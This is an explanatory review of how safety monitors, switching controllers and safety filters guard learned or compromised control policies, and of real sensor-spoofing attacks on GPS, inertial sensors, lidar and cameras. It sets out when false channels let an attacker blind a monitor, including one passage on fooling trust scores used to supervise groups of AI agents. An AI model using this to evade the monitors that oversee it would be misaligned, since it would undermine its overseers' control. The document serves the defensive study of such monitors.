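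The proof first shows that while the water level is at or below 4.85 metres, no command from the policy can raise it above 4.90 by the next check. It then shows that the safe controller, which takes over once the level is above 4.85, stops the water at 5.00 or lower. The proof relies on the pump's maximum rate but assumes nothing about the policy, which could be badly trained or under an attacker's control. Engineers therefore need to verify only the safe controller and the switching rule, which are both small.

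Nesti and colleagues also protect the monitor from the policy's software. They run the neural network under Linux in one isolated partition of a chip and put the monitor and safe controller in another, so that an intruder on the Linux side cannot alter them. In experiments with a rotary pendulum and a small rover, switching to the safe controller prevented failures of the learned component. The design deals with a compromised AI, but it trusts the sensing, which sits in the monitor's partition, so a level gauge that picks up a false echo would still mislead the monitor.

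A monitor simple enough to verify tends to be cautious, and a car that brakes for every doubtful object is not very useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for self-driving cars by sending the violated limits back to the learned planner and asking for a second plan. The monitor overrides the planner only if that plan fails too. The safety proof is short, because any plan the car carries out has either passed the check or is the safe fallback. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe plan and that a safe fallback is always available, and both must be true for the car's actual state. An earlier version of the design estimated that state from lidar. It was guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance, which made it possible to calculate a speed at which the car could always stop in time. Such a guarantee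 holds only for real reflections and does not cover pulses sent by an attacker.

### Shields and safety filters

Switching controllers takes the AI out of control entirely, whereas shielding, a method from reinforcement learning research, checks each action against a precomputed set of permitted actions. When the water level is 4.97 metres, the tank has room for another 0.6 cubic metres. If the pump responds at once, a shield can allow a command to add 0.5 cubic metres in the next minute and block a command to add 1.0 cubic metres.

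In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer with shielding or switching for machines that use large general-purpose models. Such a model would help build an explicit description of the objects around the machine and their positions, rather than drive the machine directly, and simpler software could check plans against that description. This would give a monitor something to check against where a policy otherwise goes straight from pixels to motor commands. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and perception errors pass into the description, and they want it to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

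A safety filter, which changes a command as little as possible, relies on a function h that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For the tank, h = 5 − x, where x is the level in metres, so h is the distance to the rim. The filter accepts a command only if

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If some command always satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function. With γ = 0.5, the water may use up at most half of the remaining distance in one step. From 4.0 metres it can reach 4.5, then 4.75, then 4.875, but never 5.0. The proof is that if h is positive now, half of it is positive too, so h is still positive at the next step and at every later one.

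When the policy's command fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes, found by minimising the squared difference from the original. Suppose, for simplicity, that the controller now decides once every half hour, so that full pumping with no draw-off raises the level by 1.5 metres in a step. At 2.0 metres the condition permits a rise of 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 metres, so the filter allows full pumping. At 4.8 metres it permits a rise of 0.1 metres, which is 2 cubic metres of water in half an hour instead of the 30 from full pumping.

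### The assumption that the state is known

All of these guarantees refer to x, the true state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that implementing a control barrier function requires knowing x exactly, which real systems often cannot do. If the tank's level is 4.8 metres but the gauge reports 3.0, the filter permits a rise of 1.0 metre. That rise would take the water 0.8 metres above the rim, even though the filter checked its condition correctly.

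Nanayakkara and colleagues construct a filter that tolerates noisy or estimated states. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the sensors measure the physical state directly, and considers an intruder who takes over the controller and corrupts its commands. The defence relies on the plant changing slowly. For example, a tank filled to 4.4 metres with a runaway pump takes 12 minutes to overflow, so a controller that restarts cleanly within that time can prevent the damage. The analysis covers Simplex and several restart-based designs, and Niu and colleagues tested it on the sideways motion of a Boeing 747.

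There is also a proof for monitors that make random mistakes. According to Al-Eryani, an earlier paper by Kaczmarek measures how often a monitor misses a danger or raises a false alarm, and uses these rates to bound the risk of failure over a given period. An attacker's false readings have no such rate, because the attacker chooses when the monitor is wrong.

### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

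Al-Eryani studies a mobile phone network in which a learned policy balances the load between cells. A monitor hands control to a verified fallback when a cell nears overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can buy. Others come from counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify.

The main theorem concerns a monitor that leaves the policy in charge until the state crosses the trigger. With no measurement noise and no reaction delay, this monitor keeps the plant safe against any attack on q channels if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable, which is also the condition for a controller to be able to recover the state. If the condition holds, the monitor can work out the true state and the ordinary Simplex proof applies. If it fails, an attacker can make a safe history and an unsafe one produce identical readings, so a monitor that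 does not intervene in the safe case will not intervene in the unsafe one either. This remains true even with unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the plant.

The impossibility result also assumes that the untrusted policy can drive the plant into the hidden state. In a ring of six cells, it could do so with three or more actuators but not with one or two. The attacker also needs an accurate model, although errors in the model don't always expose the attack. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model that was wrong by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of random trials. With an error of 0.5%, it did so in 76%.

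A monitor needs to determine only which side of a safety limit the plant is on, not its whole state. The condition can therefore be weaker: any difference between states that 2q missing channels could hide must not affect which side of the limit the plant is on. For example, an overflow monitor for the tank with an unknown draw-off and a suspect pump needs only the level. In the six-cell ring, with six phone-based channels and two counters, the monitor tolerated one false channel when the limit covered every cell or three of the cells, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered only the total load. Al-Eryani then tried 32 networks of different shapes. A limit on total load raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate in 78% of them, and a limit on individual cells did so in 56%. Neither helped in networks shaped like a one-way chain.

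The budget also depends on which channels might be false. If the trusted counters determine the state by themselves, the monitor can ignore the phones, and all of them may be false. Two counters on the ring were not enough to do this, and the budget was one. Three were enough, and the budget was two if any channel might be false, but six, which is every phone-based channel, if only the phones might be. Two counters that almost determine the state give none of this benefit. A tank with one float gauge wired directly to the monitor, out of any intruder's reach, meets the condition however many networked gauges it has.

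The best place for trusted sensors depends on the network. Two counters in neighbouring cells gave a budget of two, and two on opposite sides of the ring gave one, but another network could reverse that. Engineers can also overestimate the budget. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples of the plant's output, with an error of about 0.14%, and the standard test then gave a budget of three when the true budget was one. This happened because the test treats a state as observable even if it barely affects the readings. When Al-Eryani required an effect above a stated minimum, the test gave the right answer.

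The same reasoning applies to proposals to supervise a group of AI agents by scoring how well each agent's reports match what the others expect. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages has no channel that the attacker can't reach, so its budget is zero. The score detects disagreement, and an attacker can falsify the shared readings without causing any. In a simulation with five agents, every agent drew the correct conclusion from the readings it received, but the network still exceeded its limit. The lowest trust score was 0.48, on a scale where an honest agent starts at 1.00. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell to 0.02.

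### Safety at the price of availability

Below the threshold, a monitor can still keep a plant safe if it is allowed to interrupt the plant when there is no danger. For example, if the tank's controller stops the pump because one of two gauges reads 4.8 metres when the true level is 2.0, the town loses its supply unnecessarily.

Al-Eryani compared several rules on the six-cell ring, under the same attack and without noise. The plant in this test was unstable, so deviations grew quickly unless corrected. The safe limit was a load deviation of 1.

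| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one consistent state, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | never |
| Use a least-squares estimate | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Switch as soon as the consistent states disagree | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Switch when any consistent state passes the trigger | 0.580 | step 13 |
| The same, using states that are several steps old | 18.5 | step 18, too late |

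The fourth rule is the best available. The true state is always among those that fit the readings, so if all those states are inside the trigger, the true one is too. The rule waits longer than the third because it tolerates harmless disagreement. The failure in the last row comes from delay, because the monitor needs several readings to work out the consistent states, and the results describe the past until it projects them forward. The least-squares monitor also kept the plant safe in this run, but it is not guaranteed to do so in another.

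With bounded noise the fourth rule still never fails to switch when it should, whatever the sensors. Their quality determines how often the policy gets to run. To avoid needless interruptions, the sparse observability margin, which measures how strongly the readings left after removing any 2q channels respond to a change in the safety quantity, must be at least

2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here v is the bound on the noise, τ is the trigger, and τ₀ is the deviation up to which the operator wants the policy to keep running. In Al-Eryani's example, the margin was 0.913 and τ − τ₀ was 0.1. A noise bound of 0.03 requires a margin of 0.6, which the plant had. A noise bound of 0.1 requires a margin of 2.0, which the plant did not have, so the monitor would interrupt a healthy network.

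Even the best rule leaves the attacker some control, because anyone who can push a consistent state past the trigger can force the fallback at will. In a phone network the fallback means worse service, but if shutting down a plant is expensive or dangerous, causing a shutdown could be the attacker's whole aim.

A monitor with true readings can also fail if its fallback is too weak. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who used real phones to create real traffic in one cell, without falsifying anything. The system stayed safe with 2 extra sessions per period but became unsafe with 5, even though the monitor had correct load readings and switched to the fallback when it should have. That simulation followed individual sessions, but most of Al-Eryani's other results come from simplified linear models, many of them of one small network. The mechanisms are therefore more likely than the numbers to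 carry over to other plants.

### A filter for every plausible state

A safety filter can use the same principle. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) defines the plausible states as those that fit the readings if at most s sensors are false. A program finds them by leaving out each possible set of s sensors in turn and looking for states that fit all the remaining readings. For the tank with two gauges, leaving out one gauge at a time gives 2.0 and 4.8 metres. If a system is 2s-sparse observable, only the true state is plausible. If it is only s-sparse observable, there may be several plausible states, but always a finite number. With less redundancy, there can be infinitely many.

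The filter then applies the barrier condition to each plausible state and picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition for all of them. With γ = 0.5, a level of 2.0 metres permits a rise of 1.5 metres and a level of 4.8 permits 0.1, so the rise per step must stay within 0.1. The guarantee holds even if nobody learns which level is correct, because the true level is one of the two. The filter restricts the controller considerably, though. After a rise of 0.1, the plausible levels are 2.1 and 4.9, and the next rise may be only 0.05. The permitted rises add up to no more than 0.2 metres, so a tank that is really at 2.0 will never get above 2.2 until someone identifies the bad gauge.

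Tan and colleagues also prove that a safe command exists for every possible attack if any difference between states that the sensors left after removing 2s could miss has no effect on the safety limit, now or later. This is the same requirement as Al-Eryani's weaker condition. The proof assumes that the system is s-sparse observable and that h is a control barrier function. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The tank with two gauges fails it, because its two plausible states differ in the level itself, yet stopping the pump is safe in both.

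That theory ignores noise. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to noisy sensors, assuming a known bound on the error of every honest sensor. Each plausible state then becomes a small region instead of a point, and the filter has to allow for the worst state in each region. If the tank's gauges are accurate to 5 centimetres, a reading of 4.80 metres could mean a true level of 4.85 metres, so the permitted rise falls from 0.1 metres to 0.075.

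Listing the plausible states can be as slow as recovering a single state, for the same reason. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the list by calculating a cautious bound on the barrier condition directly from past readings and commands. This was faster in the paper's numerical comparisons, but it sometimes restricted the policy more than necessary.

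### Simulations and drone flights

Tan and colleagues flew the 2025 noise-tolerant filter on a drone. A drone's motion is nonlinear, but its autopilot already tracks velocity commands well, so they modelled only position and velocity along two horizontal axes, with the autopilot's response as a simple lag. The filter received two copies of each of these four quantities, and one of the eight measurements could be false. The system was then 1-sparse observable, which leaves a finite number of plausible states but not always a single one.

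In the simulation, the safe area was a 12-metre square, and the drone flew round a circuit whose corners lay 30 centimetres inside its edges. In each run, the drone first flew with an ordinary safety filter and true readings, then with the same filter while an attacker falsified one position measurement, and finally with the secure filter while the attack continued. The attacker either replaced the true value with a constant, added random noise to it, scaled it down, or shifted it by a fixed amount. Under the ordinary filter, the constant and scaled readings sent the drone out of the square, but the noise and a half-metre shift did not. With the secure filter, the drone went back inside and resumed its circuit.

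Flights with a real quadrotor in a 6-metre square gave similar results, except that the shift was now 1.5 metres and also drove the drone out. The secure filter kept the drone safe under all four attacks. Under the shift, it held the drone back on one side of the square, as a filter must when it cannot rule out the false position.

The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own GPS receiver and inertial sensors, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was an exact software copy of the first. Tan and colleagues altered one copy on its way into the filter, while the autopilot received true readings throughout. Two real sensor units would disagree a little even without an attack, so these flights were an easier test than an attack on one of two real units would be. Tan and colleagues leave separate units and physical attacks on sensors to future work. The flights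 show that the filter's calculations can run on board in real time and can bring back a drone that has already strayed, but no run had the secure filter active before the attack began.

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems. It simulates a vehicle that must stay within a band 6 metres wide and has five sensors, two of which give false readings. A remote controller used only those two sensors. Without the filter, the vehicle appeared to the controller to be following its path while it was leaving the band. An onboard filter that used all five sensors kept the vehicle inside and intervened only near the edge. The condition here is that any three sensors must determine the vehicle's state. This fails when the vehicle stands still, so stopping, an obvious way to stay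 inside the band, also removes information about where the vehicle is.

### When no command is safe in every plausible state

The theorem behind the drone filter assumes that the filter can always find a command that satisfies every condition. Tan and colleagues do not prove this, and they say that it is hard to check in general. They add that under some attacks the system risks becoming unsafe whatever it does. In the nonlinear version, a safe command always exists if the system is 2s-sparse observable, because only one state is plausible and a barrier function always has a command for it. If the system is only s-sparse observable, the existence of a safe command is again an assumption. During the flights, the drone was told to stop and hover whenever the filter found no suitable command.

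Conflicts of this kind can arise on the tank once there is a second limit, for example a minimum level of 2.0 metres for the fire hydrants. The draw-off is unknown again, and the pump has been adding 0.4 cubic metres a minute. One gauge reads 2.0 metres and falling by 2 centimetres a minute, which implies the town is using 0.8 cubic metres a minute. The other reads 4.8 metres and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, which implies the town is using nothing. Over the next half hour, the pump must supply at least 24 cubic metres if the first gauge is right and at most 2 if the second is right. No pump setting satisfies both, so the operator has to choose which limit to risk.

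Safety filters can run into this problem even without an attack. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows how to calculate in advance where several safety limits and the actuators' limits leave a permissible command. *GUARDIAN* (2026) is a safety filter for systems whose perception models may be under attack. Its guarantee depends on a stronger assumption, that one direction of control is safe for all the candidate states at once.

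If overflow is the tank's only limit, stopping the pump is a command that works in every plausible state, so the operator can give it without any reading. A hovering drone has no such command, because it stays in place only as long as its autopilot has good readings and working motors.

Conventional safety engineering treats a machine without power as safe, but a walking robot falls when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. It describes a work cell built at Siemens in which a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety-rated PLC send a stop signal to a humanoid robot. Engineers can calculate how reliable such a chain is up to the point where the signal leaves the PLC. In a conventional reference system, the parts that detect and evaluate an emergency stop have about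 six dangerous failures per billion hours. A pair of switches then cuts the power, and their reliability can also be calculated. In the humanoid, the last step is a balancing policy on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

A balancing policy cannot safely stop the robot from every position either. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a state as stoppable if the fallback controller is likely enough to reach a stable stance without a fall or a collision. They trained a network to recognise such states while a humanoid picked up an object, carried it and put it down. Most of the dangerous moments came during picking and placing, when the legs were still but the arms would hit something as the robot straightened up.

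On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states, but it would also have interrupted the robot in 30% of the safe ones. The safe and unsafe labels came from replaying the states in a simulator. In simulation, Sun and colleagues could raise detection of unsafe states above 99% by accepting more false alarms, and they argue that this meets SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. The tests on the real robot did not reach that level. In another simulated test, a floor with more grip than expected lowered detection of unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%. The network also takes its inputs from the robot's joint sensors and a camera-based position system, so a false reading could mislead the monitor and the balancing controller at once.

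## Sensor spoofing in field tests and in everyday air and sea traffic

In the drone flights with the secure safety filter, the researchers created the false reading by changing a number in software. Other researchers have misled real sensors with radio signals, sound and light. Their tests provide evidence about how many sensors an attacker can reach, from how far away and for how long, which the proofs take as given.

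### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. Three would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, and the fourth corrects for the clock's error. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. A jammer overpowers the signals so that the receiver cannot calculate a position. In spoofing, the transmitter sends imitation signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them.

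Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that receivers can accept false GPS signals because civil signals follow a published format and, at the time, carried no proof of where they came from, whereas military signals are unpredictable by design. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to authenticate their navigation messages, but this helps only receivers that check the authentication.

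In June 2013 the two researchers tested an attack on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, at the invitation of its operators. A device on the rear deck received the true signals and sent altered ones towards the antennas above the bridge. The crew had to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line. The false position drifted sideways, slowly enough to pass for an ocean current, and the captain steered to correct it. Each correction took the yacht further off its line while the display showed it on course. Once the yacht was 200 metres off, the researchers quadrupled the drift speed. At 700 metres they stopped the drift, which left the yacht on a track parallel to the planned line.

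The countermeasure they tested compares GPS with dead reckoning, a position calculated from the ship's compass heading and its speed through the water. Currents and wind push a ship sideways, so the two positions always differ somewhat, and the detector raises an alarm only when the difference is larger than currents could explain. If it compares them every few seconds, a false drift is too small to stand out, but if it waits several hours, the ship may run aground before the alarm.

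Small undetected errors in a ship's position add up, as they do in the tank's level. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the best interval between checks for the worst slow attack, allowing one false alarm a month. Even with that interval, the attack had a 90% chance of pushing a ship that must stay within 200 metres of its line past the limit unnoticed. With 3 kilometres of room the chance was 67%, and with 7 kilometres it was close to zero. The yacht's records were consistent with this. When the researchers later ran the detector on them, it missed the slow stage entirely. They made five runs, which differed only in when the checks began, and in four of them the detector caught the fast stage before the yacht was 700 metres off.

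Having the spoofing device on board made the attack easier, since an attacker on shore or on another ship would have to keep a signal on a moving target. The yacht's broken speed log also made detection harder, because the detector had to assume a constant speed. Near a coast, a crew can also compare radar echoes with the chart, though Bhatti and Humphreys note that the two often match so poorly that many crews don't trust the comparison.

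A second GPS receiver does not help, because the same false signals reach both. Two antennas can help if they are used to compare the direction each signal comes from, since real satellites are spread across the sky and a single transmitter is in one place. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this the most promising defence for ships. Psiaki and colleagues tested it on the same yacht in 2014, and it detected live false signals.

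### Inertial sensors

Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration. Together they let a drone stay level and an aircraft estimate its movement without any outside signal, so they are the usual backup for GPS. The small, cheap kind in phones and drones contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device moves, the mass shifts, and the electronics convert the shift into a reading. Sound at the right pitch also shakes the mass strongly enough to produce a reading for a movement that never happened.

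Son and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 models of gyroscope and found that sound disturbed seven of them. They then flew two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, with a speaker mounted about 10 centimetres from the sensor. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other did not, so a vulnerable sensor does not always make the drone vulnerable. Shielding the sensor with foam reduced the disturbance.

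That attack only makes the readings useless. *WALNUT* (2017), by Trippel and colleagues, tested whether sound could make an accelerometer report values that the attacker chose. Of 20 models from five manufacturers, 15 gave shifted readings and 13 could be made to follow a chosen pattern. In one demonstration, a music file played on a phone controlled a toy car by disturbing the phone's own accelerometer, which an app was using to steer the car. Trippel and colleagues also tested two software-only defences that change when the chip takes its samples. Both reduce the attacks that shift the reading, but they do not stop every attack in the paper.

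These are short-range results on cheap sensors. They don't show that anyone could do the same to an airliner's inertial system, which uses different technology, or to a drone flying past at speed. The short range also helps the defender. An attacker who spoofs GPS from many kilometres away usually can't reach the inertial sensors as well, which is why the two are worth combining.

### Lidar

A lidar builds a map of points around a vehicle by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. If a stronger pulse from another source arrives at the right moment, the lidar records that pulse instead of the echo. An attacker can use this to add a nonexistent object to the map or hide a real one.

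For years, tests of lidar attacks used low speeds and short distances. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second towards a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, and a car approaching a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The attack hid the obstacle, but it reappeared in several frames because the aim was imprecise. In the PLA-LiDAR attack, which *Navigating Threats* (2024) reviews, the attacker's car and the target drove at similar speeds, so the laser had little relative movement to follow. These tests left reasonable doubt about whether such attacks threatened cars on real roads.

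In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues answered part of that objection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They built a device that finds and follows a lidar from 110 metres away, and placed it beside a private road. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the device, 2 metres outside the lane. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards them at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each. Speed made no clear difference to the results. The results at 60 km/h for two recent lidars are below. One of them has pulse fingerprinting, so it sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejects echoes that lack the gap.

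| Distance to pedestrian | Recent lidar: attack success | Recent lidar: pedestrian detected without attack | With fingerprinting: attack success | With fingerprinting: pedestrian detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
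| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting hid the pedestrian from 70 metres away to 20. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in three seconds, and by then it is too late to brake, because stopping takes about 20 metres even without counting reaction time. The evidence that the other lidar is vulnerable is good at long range but weak close to the car. Between 20 and 30 metres, its detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so an attack success rate of 50% is difficult to tell from no attack at all.

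Fingerprinting is the countermeasure that has been tested most directly. In the laboratory, the standard attack removed at most about 20% of the points from the two fingerprinting lidars the team studied most closely. The team then developed an attack for such lidars that removed at least 96% of the points in an area wide enough to hide a person. Manufacturers added fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not for security. Sato and colleagues doubt that manufacturers can strengthen it much, because a more elaborate check either needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or shortens the lidar's range. Another feature, randomly timed pulses, blocks attacks that insert false objects by synchronising with the lidar's scan.

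There is less evidence on whether spoofing would make a car crash. Sato and colleagues also tested a small automated vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack at 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These were the highest speeds that the site and the equipment allowed. In the paper's faster tests, driving software was not controlling the car. Sato and colleagues believe that an attack on a fast car driven by software would cause a serious crash, which is a fair inference, but nobody has demonstrated it. They also point out that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences, and they notified companies that use lidars before publishing.

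The proposed defences include recognising the scattered pattern of points that the attack leaves, and slowing down when it appears. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, also covers detection. Some robots also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching each scan with previous ones or with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) scores how easily false points would disrupt this matching at each place along a route, and reports the first real-world attack on the self-positioning of a robot travelling a long distance.

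### Cameras

A camera can't tell a scene's own light from light that someone has added, and it can record light that people can't see. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), another paper led by Sato, used infrared laser light to change how traffic signs appear to cameras that lack an infrared filter. The team tested four such cameras with two kinds of sign-recognition software. Up to 100% of attacks succeeded indoors with nothing moving, and at least 80.5% succeeded outdoors with a moving vehicle. A defence that issues mathematical certificates wrongly certified at least a third of the attacked images. A detector that looked for the physical traces of laser light caught 96% of the attacks. A filter on the lens would presumably stop most of them but reduce night vision somewhat.

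That test used the kind of software found in research, but Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign-recognition functions of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers would suggest. A likely reason is that commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection from the moment the sign comes into view, because the car stores it after one correct detection. The same memory could help an attacker make the car register a sign that isn't there.

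The same caution applies to the other sensors, because a published success rate usually describes a component, and the product around it may behave quite differently. Images crafted to mislead a learned robot policy are a separate problem, because the camera works properly and the weakness is in the network.

### Sensor fusion as a countermeasure

An obvious defense against these attacks is to combine sensors that fail in different ways. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2022) found that lidar spoofing which deceived software using lidar alone did not disrupt software that combined lidar with a camera. The paper also presents an attack that places false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image. All eight widely used perception programs tested were vulnerable to this attack, including those that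 combined the two sensors. It requires more knowledge of the scene than the first attack, but the attacker still controls only one of the two sensors.

This is less surprising in light of the theory, which counts only the sensors that can determine a given quantity. A camera measures direction well and distance poorly. If the lidar supplies the distance, a false distance won't conflict with the camera data as long as the direction is right. A car with a camera and a lidar may therefore have, in effect, only one sensor for distance. Adding lidars may not help, because Sato and colleagues note that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so each area probably has only one.

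How much weight the software gives each sensor matters as much. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks from the false signal to the collision, makes many of its lidar attack chains conditional on lidar dominating sensor fusion. Otherwise, the false signal may not get past the fusion stage. Sato and colleagues think that current driverless cars rely heavily on lidar, and they call fusion far from sufficient as a defence, although their device tracks only one sensor at a time and their vehicle test did not evaluate fusion.

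Sensor fusion also requires a decision about what to do when sensors disagree, for example when the camera shows a pedestrian and the lidar does not. Braking when either sensor shows an obstacle protects against attacks that hide people from one sensor, but it lets anyone with a laser stop the car by faking a wall. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it ignores the fake wall but may run over the pedestrian. The monitors for the phone network involve the same trade-off between safety and availability. For cars the choice is harder because a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous.

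None of the road tests here combined normal driving speed, a recent lidar, fused inputs and the car's own software in control, so any claim about whether fusion protects a car on the road is still partly guesswork.

### Interference in everyday air traffic

Unlike the other attacks, GPS interference happens every day. IATA, the airlines' trade association, publishes the most consistent figures. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data recorded aboard aircraft rather than voluntary pilot reports. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.) Aircraft lost the GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. From August 2021 to the end of 2025, IATA counted about 1.5 million losses over 30.7 million flights.

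A lost signal mostly indicates jamming. A spoofed flight may not appear in IATA's loss figures at all, because a receiver that accepts a false signal has not lost its signal, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. RTÉ cites more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024 and a rise of 193% between 2023 and 2025. IATA's loss rate rose by 43% over the same two years. All of these sources point to an increase, but their figures are not directly comparable because they count different things.

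IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate interference that affects civil aviation. Most of the affected airliners are therefore probably bystanders to signals meant for drones or missiles. Nobody is adjusting the false position to keep it plausible, as the researchers did on the yacht, so this record provides little evidence of how well crews would cope with someone who did.

*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin that the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) revised in July, reports that crews usually notice jamming at once but find spoofing harder to recognise. No dedicated alert tells them which of the two they are facing. A false position also affects other equipment that depends on it. The terrain warning system, for example, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so it may order the crew to pull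 up when no mountain is nearby. In some cases this led to a steep climb that had not been coordinated with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over warnings about other aircraft, which makes such a climb more dangerous in busy airspace. EASA had already told operators in 2024 that pilots were reacting to these false warnings.

The bulletin also lists uncommanded turns, wrong wind and ground speeds, and clock and fuel calculation errors as possible effects. Some of these effects last longer than the interference. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often took more than half an hour to recover, and EASA warns that a misleading position can appear later, during the approach. A controller that trusts a sensor again as soon as the aircraft leaves the affected area would be wrong in those cases.

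The main countermeasures are old ones. EASA and IATA tell crews to check GPS against ground radio beacons, inertial systems and air traffic control, and ask governments to keep the beacons running. IATA also wants controllers to have a low-altitude warning that is based on air pressure and independent of GPS. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland, and the crew broke off and landed on time from another direction. EASA has not classed the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory orders, which suggests it thinks these measures are working for now.

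Responding to GPS spoofing in flight depends on pilots recognising the problem. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 30 student pilots each flew three simulated flights with false navigation data. All of them at first suspected a failed instrument. They took 47 seconds on average to respond, with the most experienced group averaging 42 seconds and beginners 52. Experienced students handled the flights better, but even they often did not identify spoofing. The simulation was harder than reality in some ways, since it left out alarms and air traffic control, and easier in others, because it could not falsify the moving map. Thirty students also can't represent airline crews. Still, a person checking the automation responds only after a delay.

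### Ships and the grounding of the MSC Antonia

Ships face the same interference. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that it affected seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California on 29 January 2026. The source of such interference is often inferred. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) blames a Russian ship for interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November, but RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS.

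In May 2025, the reports from the Red Sea were frequent enough that MSCIO (2025), the maritime security centre of the EU's naval operation off East Africa, advised masters to consider navigating without electronics. By September it had received fewer reports, but it warned masters not to rely on the low numbers.

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah. Within days, several ship-tracking firms blamed GPS interference, based on the ship's record from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions by radio to avoid collisions. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) says that the record contains large jumps and at one point puts the ship about 80 kilometres inland. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025), published three days after the accident, still called the cause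 speculation. On the same day, Schuler (2025), *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that the analytics firm Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause. Two days later, Schuler (2025) reported another firm's conclusion under the headline *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*.

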